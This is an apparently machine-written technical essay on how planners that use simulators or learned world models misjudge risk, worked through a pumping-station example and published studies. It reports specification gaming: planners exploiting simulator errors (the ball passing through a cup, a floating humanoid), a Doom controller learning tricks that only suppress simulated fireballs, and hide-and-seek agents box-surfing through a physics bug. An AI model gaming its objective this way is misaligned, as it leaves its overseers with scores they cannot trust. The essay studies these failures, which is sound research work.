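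Power grids show the same pattern. Every 15 minutes to an hour, grid operators run a program that uses fixed estimates of demand to find the cheapest output for each generator without overloading any line. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, tested this approach on a standard 118-bus test grid with 5% of its supply from wind, which the program fixed at its average output. The plan kept every line safely within its limit when the wind was average. When the wind at each site varied with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, five lines exceeded their limits at least 8% of the time.

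In a simulation of the Polish national grid, 18 wind farms supplied 20% of the power. Under the plan made for average wind, two lines exceeded their limits half the time and another did so a third of the time. A line that the plan loads exactly to its limit would be expected to exceed it half the time.

Their alternative is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of overloading each line to stay below a chosen value. They used the DC approximation, and because its equations are linear, normally distributed wind gives a normally distributed flow with mean m and standard deviation s. A 2.27% chance of exceeding the limit in one direction corresponds to two standard deviations, and the constraint becomes

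m + 2s ≤ limit

Both m and s depend on how the generators share the load, so the program can lower the risk by changing the average flow or making the line less sensitive to wind. On the Polish grid, the chance-constrained plan cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 and raised cost by less than 1%. Adjusting only the generators near the overloaded lines would not have been enough. In a smaller test grid, the generators whose output changed most had no obvious connection to that grid's overloaded lines.

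The calculated probabilities depend on the assumed distribution. Bienstock and colleagues tested this on a model of the US Pacific Northwest grid. They planned for normally distributed wind, limiting each line's overload probability to 2.27%, and then drew the wind from other distributions. The worst overload probability ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%, reaching its highest value under a strongly lopsided distribution. A 25% error in average wind raised the worst probability to as much as 15%, but with the same error in the standard deviation it stayed below 6%. Even a rough estimate of the scatter is therefore useful, but it doesn't protect against a forecast that is wrong on average.

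### Predictions with and without data behind them

So far the stand-in's prediction has been right on average, but often it is right only near the conditions its builders had records for. If engineers fitted the station's stand-in to storms of up to 30 mm of rain, it will still return a peak level for a 60 mm storm, to the nearest centimetre and in the same format as for smaller storms.

Many models can fit the same few records yet make different predictions where there are no records. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) uses the term "model bias" for what happens when a designer selects one of these models and treats it as certainly correct. With fewer records, more models remain plausible, and the selected one is less likely to be right.

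The best-known demonstration comes from PILCO, a method for teaching robots with very little data. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) applied it to a simulated cart with a freely swinging pole. The controller must push the cart back and forth until the pole swings up, then balance it. PILCO starts with random pushes and fits a model to the recorded motion. It uses the model to improve the controller, tries the controller on the cart, adds the new data and repeats. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a variance for each state and action. The variance is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them.

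Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time when the method used the model's mean and variance, and 0% of the time when it used only the mean from the same kind of model. Both versions allowed for uncertainty about the pole's starting position, so the difference came only from whether they also allowed for uncertainty about the model.

Deisenroth and colleagues explain that the random pushes rarely bring the pole near upright, so the first models have to extrapolate to the states that matter most. Without the variance, the predicted paths are essentially arbitrary and end far from the target, where the cost is almost the same everywhere. Small changes to the controller therefore make no difference, and the search has no direction in which to improve. With the variance, the predicted paths spread widely, and some reach the target. This lowers the expected cost and leads the controller to try those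 states, which supplies the missing data.

Partial information about the variance gave results in between. With a faster calculation that tends to underestimate the variance, the success rate on the same task was about 83%, compared with about 95% with the more careful calculation.

The 0% result is an extreme case, because the learner had only seconds of data and had to discover the target region, whereas an action ranker usually has longer records and a short list of known actions. Later comparisons were also more favorable to deterministic models. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021) combined several kinds of learned model with a planner that tries random sequences of actions. The deterministic models did as well as the probabilistic ones, or slightly better, except in an environment where the same action could lead to several distinct futures.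 There, models that could represent separate outcomes did much better. The planner may explain part of the difference from PILCO, since random trials don't need a direction of improvement and so cannot stall when there isn't one.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports no consensus on whether probabilistic models are necessary. It finds a deterministic model sufficient when the randomness is small and there is only one likely outcome. The station's three pumping actions don't meet these conditions, because delayed pumping has two likely outcomes, one in which the tank overflows and one in which it doesn't.

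Current methods represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, the most direct way to represent randomness in the world is to draw a random variable at each simulated step, so that repeated runs produce a range of futures. For uncertainty about the model itself, developers train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Large differences suggest that the networks are extrapolating. A single network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data, and adding random draws to it doesn't fix that overconfidence.

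Single-future models are still common. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes them as typical of JEPA models, a popular family that predicts a compact summary of the next camera image instead of its pixels. A robot that plans around a single prediction of what is in a closed drawer will fail if the drawer holds something else. The paper proposes a replacement that predicts several possible contents and compares looking inside with going straight for the goal. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* leaves the learned model unchanged and adds a planner that estimates whether the agent can still reach the goal. On nine tasks with random, irreversible outcomes, this planner had the highest average success rate of those tested.

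*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) argues that decisions can depend on the structure of the uncertainty, so a range on its own may not be enough. Suppose overflow starts at 100 cm, and half of all storms peak at 80 cm and half at 110 cm. The mean is 95 cm and the standard deviation is 15 cm. A normal distribution with those values puts the chance of overflow at 37%, but the true chance is 50%.

### When the single future is enough

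For one class of problems, planning with a single future gives the best possible action however large the randomness is. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, credits this result to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a planner who acts over several periods. Under certain conditions, the best first action is the same as it would be if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. The usual conditions are:

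1. Linear dynamics: the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise.
2. Quadratic cost: the cost depends on the states and actions only through their squares, products and first powers.
3. Additive noise: the random part is simply added on, is independent from one step to the next, and doesn't change in size with the state or the action.

The planner must also use the correct mean and be free to let the state go anywhere, at the quadratic price.

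The single-step version shows why this works. Suppose the station pumps a volume a, the storm brings a volume W with mean w, and the cost is the squared difference. Writing a − W as (a − w) + (w − W) and squaring gives a cross term that averages zero, which leaves

average cost of a = (a − w)² + variance of W

The variance is the same for every action, so it cannot change the ranking. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of course notes, shows that this holds for any set of actions, whether a list of four or a continuous range. The predicted cost is still too low by exactly the variance.

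The QuantEcon lecture checks the several-step version on a problem where a controller tries to keep a quantity near zero. The quantity shrinks by 10% at each step but is also subject to random shocks. At every noise level from zero to 3, the best rule is to push back by about 52% of the current deviation, while the long-run expected loss rises by about 28 times the variance of the noise. An operator who saw only the deterministic forecast would get the right recommendation but might greatly underestimate the loss.

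The result can fail when any one of the conditions does. The first condition fails if the cost is the distance between a and W instead of the squared difference. In an example from the same course notes, the action is −1 or +1. With one choice of numbers, W is −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the rest, so its mean is zero. Both actions are a distance of 1 from the mean, so planning with the mean gives no reason to prefer either. But −1 costs 1 on average and +1 costs 2.96. The notes prove that for costs of this kind, the average cost of the plan based on the mean is at most three times the minimum.

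A penalty that jumps at a limit has no such ceiling. If the penalty for an overflow at the station were 5,000 instead of 50, the stand-in would still predict no overflow and rank delayed pumping above the other two pumping actions. The average value of delayed pumping would be about −2,094, while pumping now would still be worth 4.8.

Noise that grows with the action breaks the third condition. Suppose the station needs to remove a volume T, and orders a volume a, but the pumps deliver a(1 + e), where e averages zero and has variance v. The average squared shortfall or excess is

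(T − a)² + v · a²

Under the deterministic plan, the order is a = T. The average loss is actually lowest at a = T/(1 + v), because ordering less also reduces the scatter. With a standard deviation of 50%, v is 0.25 and the best order is 0.8T. Ordering the full volume makes the average loss 25% higher than it would be at 0.8T. A stand-in makes this kind of mistake when its builders treat an action's effect as exact and put all the randomness in the weather.

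Ignoring noise in nonlinear dynamics can do little harm when the noise is small and the controller replans after every step. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) studies a controller that treats its predictions as certain, carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. If the dynamics and objective are smooth and the state is unconstrained, the loss from ignoring the noise grows with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation σ. This is because the error in the chosen action is proportional to σ², and near a minimum the loss is proportional to the square of that error. When the noise is small, halving it therefore divides the loss by about 16.

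Messerer and colleagues tested this on an unstable system with a steep penalty for falling below a lower bound. The noise took one of two values at each of ten steps, so they could compute all 1,024 possible paths exactly. At low noise, the loss followed the fourth-power rule. Above a noise level of about 0.1, the rule broke down for the larger starting values because the penalty near the bound began to matter. They conclude that planning with uncertainty should bring a significant improvement only when disturbances are large or there are constraints. The pumping station has both a large disturbance (a scatter of 5 cm) and a constraint (a hard limit 1 cm above the predicted peak of its delayed-pumping plan).

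Their result also depends on replanning after every step. A ranker that repeats its loop every few minutes can correct a rising tank level if the pumps have time to lower it, but it cannot reverse an overflow that has already happened.

Certainty equivalence also assumes that the planner has the right equations. Hansen and Sargent extend it to a planner who doubts those equations in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*. When the dynamics are linear and the goals are quadratic, the planner can still work out the best response as if the future were known, and needs to change only the forecasts it uses.

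### The practical case for determinism

The exact repeatability that helps researchers compare controllers also makes a ranker easier to audit. If an action's score in the same state changes after a software update, the update caused the change, whereas with a random simulator someone would first have to rule out chance. An investigator can rerun the calculation behind last month's recommendation and get the same numbers, and a reviewer can trace by hand why delayed pumping scored 10 and partial pumping scored 8.

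A ranker can keep those advantages and still account for randomness. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses program code written by a language model for a simulator's fixed rules and a separate probabilistic model for whatever varies, so a reviewer can read the fixed rules as ordinary code. Bienstock and colleagues' chance-constrained program contains no random draws. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the wind as inputs and solves an ordinary optimisation problem, so the same forecast gives the same plan each time. The station's engineers could run their stand-in on a fixed file of 200 past storms. Every run would be repeatable, and the share of storms that overflowed the tank would estimate the probability of overflow, which a single run leaves out. Any error in the stand-in's equations would still affect all 200 runs.

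## How longer plans exploit the simulator's errors

So far the ranker has chosen one action at a time. Suppose it now plans the pumping station's next hour in five-minute steps, with the same four choices at each step. That gives 4¹² possible plans, or about 16.8 million. With so many plans, the optimizer's curse alone makes the top plan's score an overestimate, and planning over several steps adds two more problems. Each simulated step starts from the result of the one before, so errors can build up. The plan also determines which states the simulation passes through, so a search for the best plan can find states where the stand-in's errors make the plan look better than it is. This second problem, in which a planner prefers a plan because the simulator is wrong about it, is called model exploitation.

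### How small errors compound

Suppose the stand-in starts from the correct state and adds an error of at most ε at each step. Let L be the factor by which one step enlarges or shrinks an error that is already there. The error e then satisfies

e(t + 1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε

After t steps it is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

| L | Largest error after 12 steps | Largest error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
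| 0.8 | 4.7ε | 5.0ε |
| 1 | 12ε | 30ε |
| 1.1 | 21ε | 164ε |

A room that drifts back to the outdoor temperature has L below 1, so old errors fade, while a falling pole has L above 1, so they grow. A storage tank has L close to 1, because a tank that is 1 cm fuller than predicted stays 1 cm fuller. If the station's stand-in predicts that the pumps lower the water 1 cm more per step than they really do, its prediction is 12 cm too low after an hour (12 steps). When it predicts a level of 90 cm, the real level is 102 cm.

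The error in a plan's total score can grow even faster, because the total sums the errors from every step. For L = 1, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on this error that grows with the square of the plan's length. Errors of 0, ε, 2ε and so on add up to ε · H(H − 1)/2 over H steps, which is 66ε for 12 steps and 276ε for 24.

These are upper limits, and errors in different directions partly cancel. But a search through millions of plans tends to pick one whose errors add up to make it look better than it is.

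### How a search finds the errors

Suppose the station's stand-in subtracts 5 cm from the water level for every step of pumping, and its programmer forgot to stop the level from falling below zero. The tank is at 20 cm, electricity is cheap for the next hour, and a storm will then add 110 cm. Looking two hours ahead, the planner calculates that 12 steps of cheap pumping will bring the level to −40 cm, so the storm will raise it only to 70 cm. In reality, the tank is empty after four steps, and the storm would fill it to 110 cm, which is 10 cm over the limit. A plan that keeps pumping during the storm would work, but it scores lower because it uses more expensive electricity.

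This error would not affect a ranker that looked only one step ahead. The stand-in correctly predicts that one step of pumping lowers the level from 20 cm to 15 cm, and it reaches the impossible states only after a sequence of actions.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found that a planner can exploit errors in learned simulators. They trained neural networks on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated systems, then gave the same planner either a network or the true simulator. In a task where a ball on a string must be caught in a cup, the network correctly predicted collisions between ball and cup on recorded movements, but the planner found movements for which it predicted that the ball would pass straight through the bottom of the cup. For a humanoid body, the planner found a plan that the network predicted would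 leave the body floating in midair.

With the true simulator, the planner rarely predicted more reward than it received, but with the networks it often did. Since the planner was the same, the networks' errors caused the difference. On the four simpler systems, the most common gap between predicted and received reward was zero, and total reward was only slightly lower than with the true simulator. On the humanoid, the planner overestimated its reward at almost every step and failed the task.

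Average accuracy was not a reliable guide to which networks were safe to plan with. In the ball-and-cup task, planning earned a high reward only with networks that predicted in coarse time steps, although their squared error was about ten times that of networks with finer steps. For this task, a network must predict that the ball cannot pass through the cup, but it doesn't need to predict the ball's path accurately after the ball hits the cup.

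*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulators of 26 Atari games. Its method replaces one pair of simulated video frames at a time with the real pair and measures how much the error in the predicted score falls. The errors were concentrated at the few moments when a game awards points or ends. The deterministic simulators missed some of these events, and small timing errors explained little of this. An overflow at the pumping station is a similar event. A stand-in could predict the water level well on an average day and still miss the moment it crosses 100 cm.

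Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, recounts a 2020 experiment in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area by pushing them through a wall at the right angle.

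*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why planners run into such errors so often in learned simulators. Planners try action sequences that lead to states rare or absent in the training data, where the predictions are worst. Later steps then start from those bad predictions.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known early demonstration comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

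1. A program that moved at random played 10,000 games, which the researchers recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current state and action. It produced a probability distribution with several peaks, so it could represent separate possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire.
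4. An evolutionary search adjusted a small controller to survive as long as possible inside the second network's simulation, without playing the real game.
5. The researchers then tested the controller in the real game.

A setting called temperature controls how random the simulation is, from almost deterministic near zero to more random at higher values.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
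|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The number after each ± sign measures how much scores varied. For comparison, random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best earlier result was 820 ± 58.

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost to the end in the simulation but scored only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. That gap is small relative to the variation between games, so it is safer to say that the controller had learned nothing useful than that it was worse than random. It learned nothing because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. "No fireball" was always the likelier next moment, and the simulation had too little randomness to produce the alternative. Since nearly every controller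 survived, dodging gave a controller no advantage in the search.

The near-deterministic simulation had therefore lost the hazard. In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller also actively exploited the simulation's errors. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some runs, and others that put out fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the second network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

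Added randomness helped by bringing back the fireballs, since random draws sometimes led to the less likely outcome. It also made tricks unreliable if they depended on an exact sequence of predicted states, whereas dodging works in many slightly different situations. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, so the controller scored higher in the game than in training.

Too much randomness made the simulation worse for training. Simulated fireballs moved unpredictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason, so survival depended less on what the controller did. With randomness set to 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task. The controller also took fewer risks, and its scores varied only a quarter as much as at 1.15. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding bad games might prefer the 1.30 controller.

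The simulated scores ranked a temperature of 0.10 first, but it was the worst setting in the real game. Only tests in the real game could show that 1.15 was best.

The Doom result comes from one game and small networks trained only on random play, so it doesn't show that deterministic simulators always fail. Lutter and colleagues found that deterministic networks supported planning about as well as stochastic ones on four of their five systems, provided that training covered several steps at a time and the planner averaged over several networks. But those systems had deterministic physics, while in Doom whether a monster fires depends partly on chance.

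### Exploitation as a reversed preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a precise definition. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

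The simulator gives a higher score to the policy that is worse in reality, as in the earlier pumping station example. With a scatter of 5 cm in the peak level, partial pumping is worth 6.9 on average and delayed pumping −11.0, but the simulator scores them 8 and 10.

The paper's main theorem gives conditions that guarantee such reversals. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy and every slightly different version of it. If the simulator and the real system each value some of these policies more than others, and they don't rank the policies in exactly the same order, then the simulator reverses the order of at least one pair.

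The proof compares how the two values change as the policy changes. With finitely many states and actions, each value is a smooth function of the action probabilities, so at any policy there is a direction of adjustment that increases it fastest. There are two cases:

1. Somewhere in the open set, the two directions differ. Then some small adjustment raises the real value and lowers the simulated one. A small step in that direction and a small step the opposite way give a reversed pair.
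2. The two directions agree everywhere in the open set. The paper shows that the simulator and the real system must then order all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, however small. It also holds for the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

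If two orderings differ, either they reverse a pair or one has a tie where the other has a preference. The theorem rules out orderings that differ only by ties, so at least one pair must be reversed. This is less alarming than "inevitable" suggests, because the theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would ever choose one of the affected policies. It also covers only systems with finitely many states and actions.

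The theorem doesn't cover a ranker with a short list of fixed actions, because the list doesn't include slightly different versions of each action. But there is no general guarantee for such lists either. For simplified reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that almost any finite list of policies allows a reward that orders the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this result doesn't carry over to simulators. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing and one is always in between. Every possible simulator ranks these three in their true order.

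That example is harmless because no simulator could mislead anyone about those three policies. It shows only that a short list of policies doesn't guarantee the result Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards. The paper leaves open which finite lists do.

For a particular list, the answer depends on quantities such as the scatter in the station's peak levels. Four actions make only six pairs, which engineers could check one by one, but the 16.8 million hour-long plans make about 140 trillion.

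### How far ahead a plan can safely look

The same paper also proves a positive result for people who can tolerate small reversals. Assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Three quantities matter:

1. The tolerated reversal r. The simulator passes if there is no pair of policies for which the real system prefers one by more than r and the simulator prefers the other by more than r.
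2. The model error δ. For one state and action, this is half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state, ignoring signs. δ is the largest such value over all states and actions. It runs from 0 for a perfect simulator to 1.
3. The effective horizon. If a planner multiplies the weight of each later reward by γ, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead it looks. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps.

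No reversal larger than r can occur if the effective horizon is at most

H = [ (1 + r) + √( (1 − r)² + 4r/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerated reversal of 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.1 gives about 4.2. Doubling a long safe horizon requires cutting the model error to about a quarter. A reversal of 1 also matters more in a short plan, because the highest possible total equals the effective horizon. It is 9% of that total at 11 steps and 24% at 4.2.

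The formula follows from a limit that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. For an effective horizon h, a policy's real and simulated values can differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For a reversal larger than r, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2r. They can add up to at most 2B, so no such reversal is possible if B ≤ r. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

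Some systems reach this limit exactly. One example is a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. It has two buttons, one that is safe and one that breaks the machine with probability δ at each press. In the simulator, the two buttons are swapped.

### What the safe horizon means for a deterministic stand-in

The next step is a derivation from the paper's definition of δ, not a result in the paper. A deterministic stand-in gives probability 1 to a single next state. Let p be the probability that the real system moves to exactly that state. The two probabilities for the predicted state differ by 1 − p. The real system's probabilities for all other states add up to 1 − p, while the stand-in gives them zero. The error at that state and action is therefore

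½ [ (1 − p) + (1 − p) ] = 1 − p

and δ is the largest value of 1 − p over all states and actions. For a tolerated reversal of 1, the safe horizons are:

| Chance that the real system does exactly what the stand-in predicts, in the worst case | Model error δ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 1 | 2 |

A planner with an effective horizon of 2 hardly looks ahead. Its γ is 0.5, so the next step's reward counts half as much as the current one, and the reward after that counts a quarter as much.

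Suppose the station's program rounds water levels to the nearest centimetre, and the real level after five minutes varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the prediction is a whole number of centimetres, the real level rounds to the same number only 38% of the time. This gives δ = 0.62 and a safe horizon of about 2.3 steps, or less than 12 minutes. With a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the levels match 98.8% of the time and the safe horizon is about 10 steps.

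A random simulator with the correct probabilities would have δ = 0 however noisy the system was, so its horizon would have no limit. The deterministic simulator's horizon is short because it replaces a range of outcomes with a single one.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so a plan that goes beyond the safe horizon may still be good. One reason is that δ doesn't reflect the size of an error. Predicting 90 cm when the level is 91 cm counts as much as predicting 90 cm when the tank has overflowed. Under the conditions for certainty equivalence, a deterministic stand-in can have δ = 1 and still recommend the best action. Another reason is that δ depends on the single worst state and action, even if no sensible plan would involve them.

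*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the limit with actual reversals in small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10. Each example pairs a reference model with a different second model, and the policies differ only in how often they take one of two actions.

| Model error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
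| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with the largest error of the three caused a much smaller reversal than the model with an error of 0.64. Model error therefore limits how large a reversal can be, but it poorly predicts the size of a particular reversal.

### Predicted and actual returns in recent tests

Some planners that use learned simulators predict their own results well. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that improves a few candidate action sequences inside a learned simulator and replans after every action. On a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright, predicted and actual total reward differed only slightly across three training runs with ten test episodes each.

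Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon and constant replanning are probably the reason. The comparison covers only one task and doesn't vary the horizon or the replanning, so it can't test that explanation. In separate tests, they found looking further ahead lowered the score on some tasks. They suggest the simulator may have been inaccurate over longer plans, especially beyond the length used in its training.

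A planner with a short horizon still needs to estimate what will happen after its last step, and that estimate can also be wrong. Spieler and Behnke examined such estimates in the existing planner TD-MPC2 on the harder task of making a simulated dog run. The estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers favour inputs for which a learned simulator wrongly predicts large rewards or complete safety. The problem is worse when the simulator has learned only from a fixed set of records, because no later experience corrects its predictions for actions outside them. Younger therefore trains the estimate of reward after the plan's last step only on actions that appear in the records. Spieler and Behnke's simulators, by contrast, could learn from attempts made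 during training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* also uses new experience to address the problem, by running the planner's own action sequences in the true simulator and adding the results to the training data. A stand-in that engineers fit once and do not update is closer to Younger's case.

Plans can also be too short. In robot-control tests, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) gave a planner only the opening observation, after which it had to rely on its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when planning five steps ahead and 36% when planning thirty steps ahead. When the five-step planner received the real outcome and replanned after every step, its success rate rose only to 30%. Replanning corrected its estimate of the current state, but five steps were still too few to judge progress towards a distant target.

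A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the planner is exploiting the simulator's errors. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates two ways a planner can add failures of its own. It can miss a plan that the simulator rates highly and that would have worked, or it can choose a plan that the simulator overrates. A more thorough search helps with the first problem but may make the second worse. Comparing the predicted return with the received return helps tell them apart, because a planner that missed a better plan can still correctly predict the return of the plan it chose.

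At the pumping station, replanning would limit the damage from the simulator's failure to stop the water level at zero. When the storm arrived, the ranker would receive a reading of 0 cm instead of the −40 cm in its plan. It would then predict an overflow and start pumping at the higher price. The mistake would cost money but cause no flood, as long as the pumps could keep up with the rain.

Replanning cannot help if the danger is missing from every new plan. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested a planner in a driving simulator. While the planner's learned model was receiving real observations, the model's internal state contained a usable signal of obstacles ahead. The signal faded once the model was predicting without observations, and after 15 predicted steps the separation between "obstacle" and "no obstacle" had shrunk by 57%. The planner avoided none of the obstacles, even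 though it had information about them at the start of each plan. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true coordinates, it avoided all 28.

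## Risks the simulator cannot represent

The pumping station's diversion still ranks first with a score of 11, but it sends the water through an old culvert, and the stand-in has no variable for the culvert's condition. Suppose the culvert collapses one time in five when the station uses it, and a collapse costs 50. The diversion is then worth on average

11 − 0.2 × 50 = 1

| Action | Stand-in's score | Stand-in's rank | Realised value | True rank |
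|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delay pumping | 10 | 2 | −11.0 | 4 |
| B: pump partly | 8 | 3 | 6.9 | 1 |
| C: pump now | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 2 |
| D: divert through an old culvert | 11 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |

The realised values of the three pumping actions account for the overflow probabilities calculated earlier. The true order from best to worst is B, C, D, A, so the stand-in's top two actions are the worst two. An operator who accepts the recommendation gets a value of 1 instead of 6.9, a regret of 5.9.

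### Why a missing risk is worse than a poor estimate

An unmodelled risk enters the score as exactly zero, and almost any estimate would be better. If an engineer guessed that the culvert collapses one time in ten, half the real rate, the diversion would be worth 11 − 5 = 6, less than partial pumping. Any guess above about 0.08 gives the right choice if the other values are correct. Thompson and Smith argue more generally in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they rest on people's best estimates of real-world quantities than on "optimal" values from imperfect simulations.

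Giving risk more weight doesn't help, because a risk the simulator cannot represent is scored as zero whatever its weight. It can even increase the diversion's lead. Suppose the ranker already uses the correct overflow probabilities. Raising λ from 50 to 200 lowers the score for partial pumping to 3.4 and leaves the score for pumping now at 5.0, so the diversion's lead over the next-best action grows from 4.1 to 6.0. Modelling the tank more accurately has a similar effect. When the stand-in ignored scatter in the water level, delayed pumping scored 10 and the diversion led by only 1.

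If the stand-in simulator is otherwise accurate, an action's score exceeds its realised value by the average harm the simulator leaves out. The actions with the most unmodelled harm are therefore the most overrated.

Shrinking the estimates doesn't remove this error either. It lowered the diversion's score from 11 to 8.0 and partial pumping's from 8 to 7.8. Subtracting the average overflow penalty reduces partial pumping to 6.7, so the diversion ranks first again. The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, but leaving out a harm always makes an action look better. An operator would have to suspect a problem with the culvert and lower the prior mean for it specifically. Running the stand-in on 200 past storms wouldn't reveal the problem, because the stand-in can't simulate a collapse.

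The problem may stay hidden for some time. The culvert has a 51% chance of surviving three uses (0.8³), and each success seems to confirm the stand-in. Because the culvert's condition isn't an input to the ranker, it would keep scoring the diversion 11 even after a collapse.

### What optimisation does to whatever the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that optimises an incomplete goal. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The machine's objective, called a proxy, depends on only some of these attributes. The attributes compete for shared resources, so at the limit of what is achievable, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

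Their first theorem says that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were still higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The floor might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

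1. Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unachievable or worse than any chosen level. This can happen when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or costs more.
2. The machine keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its highest achievable value, or increases without limit.
3. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

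Under these conditions, the result holds for every optimisation method and for every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The site's real value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with the values in the first row:

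| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. Past the middle row, further optimisation does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it started.

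*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem of specifying rewards to economists' principal–agent models, in which someone who rewards measurable results can get outcomes they didn't want. The same can happen at the pumping station because the stand-in simulator leaves out culvert collapse. The operators' goal counts a collapse as a harm, but the score can depend only on what the simulator computes.

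A ranker with a short list meets only some of the theorem's conditions. The station's score omits something valuable, and the possible loss is large, since a collapse costs more than four times what the diversion saves. The diversion also involves a trade-off, because it saves electricity by putting load on the culvert, while the other three actions don't involve the culvert. The ranker doesn't meet the condition of continued optimisation, because it picks one of four fixed actions and cannot search for a fifth that saves slightly more by loading the culvert more heavily.

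The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the top action on a short list is harmful, but the exchange in its proof still applies to any two actions on the list. If two actions are otherwise equal but one saves a little more by worsening something the score omits, the ranker will choose that one.

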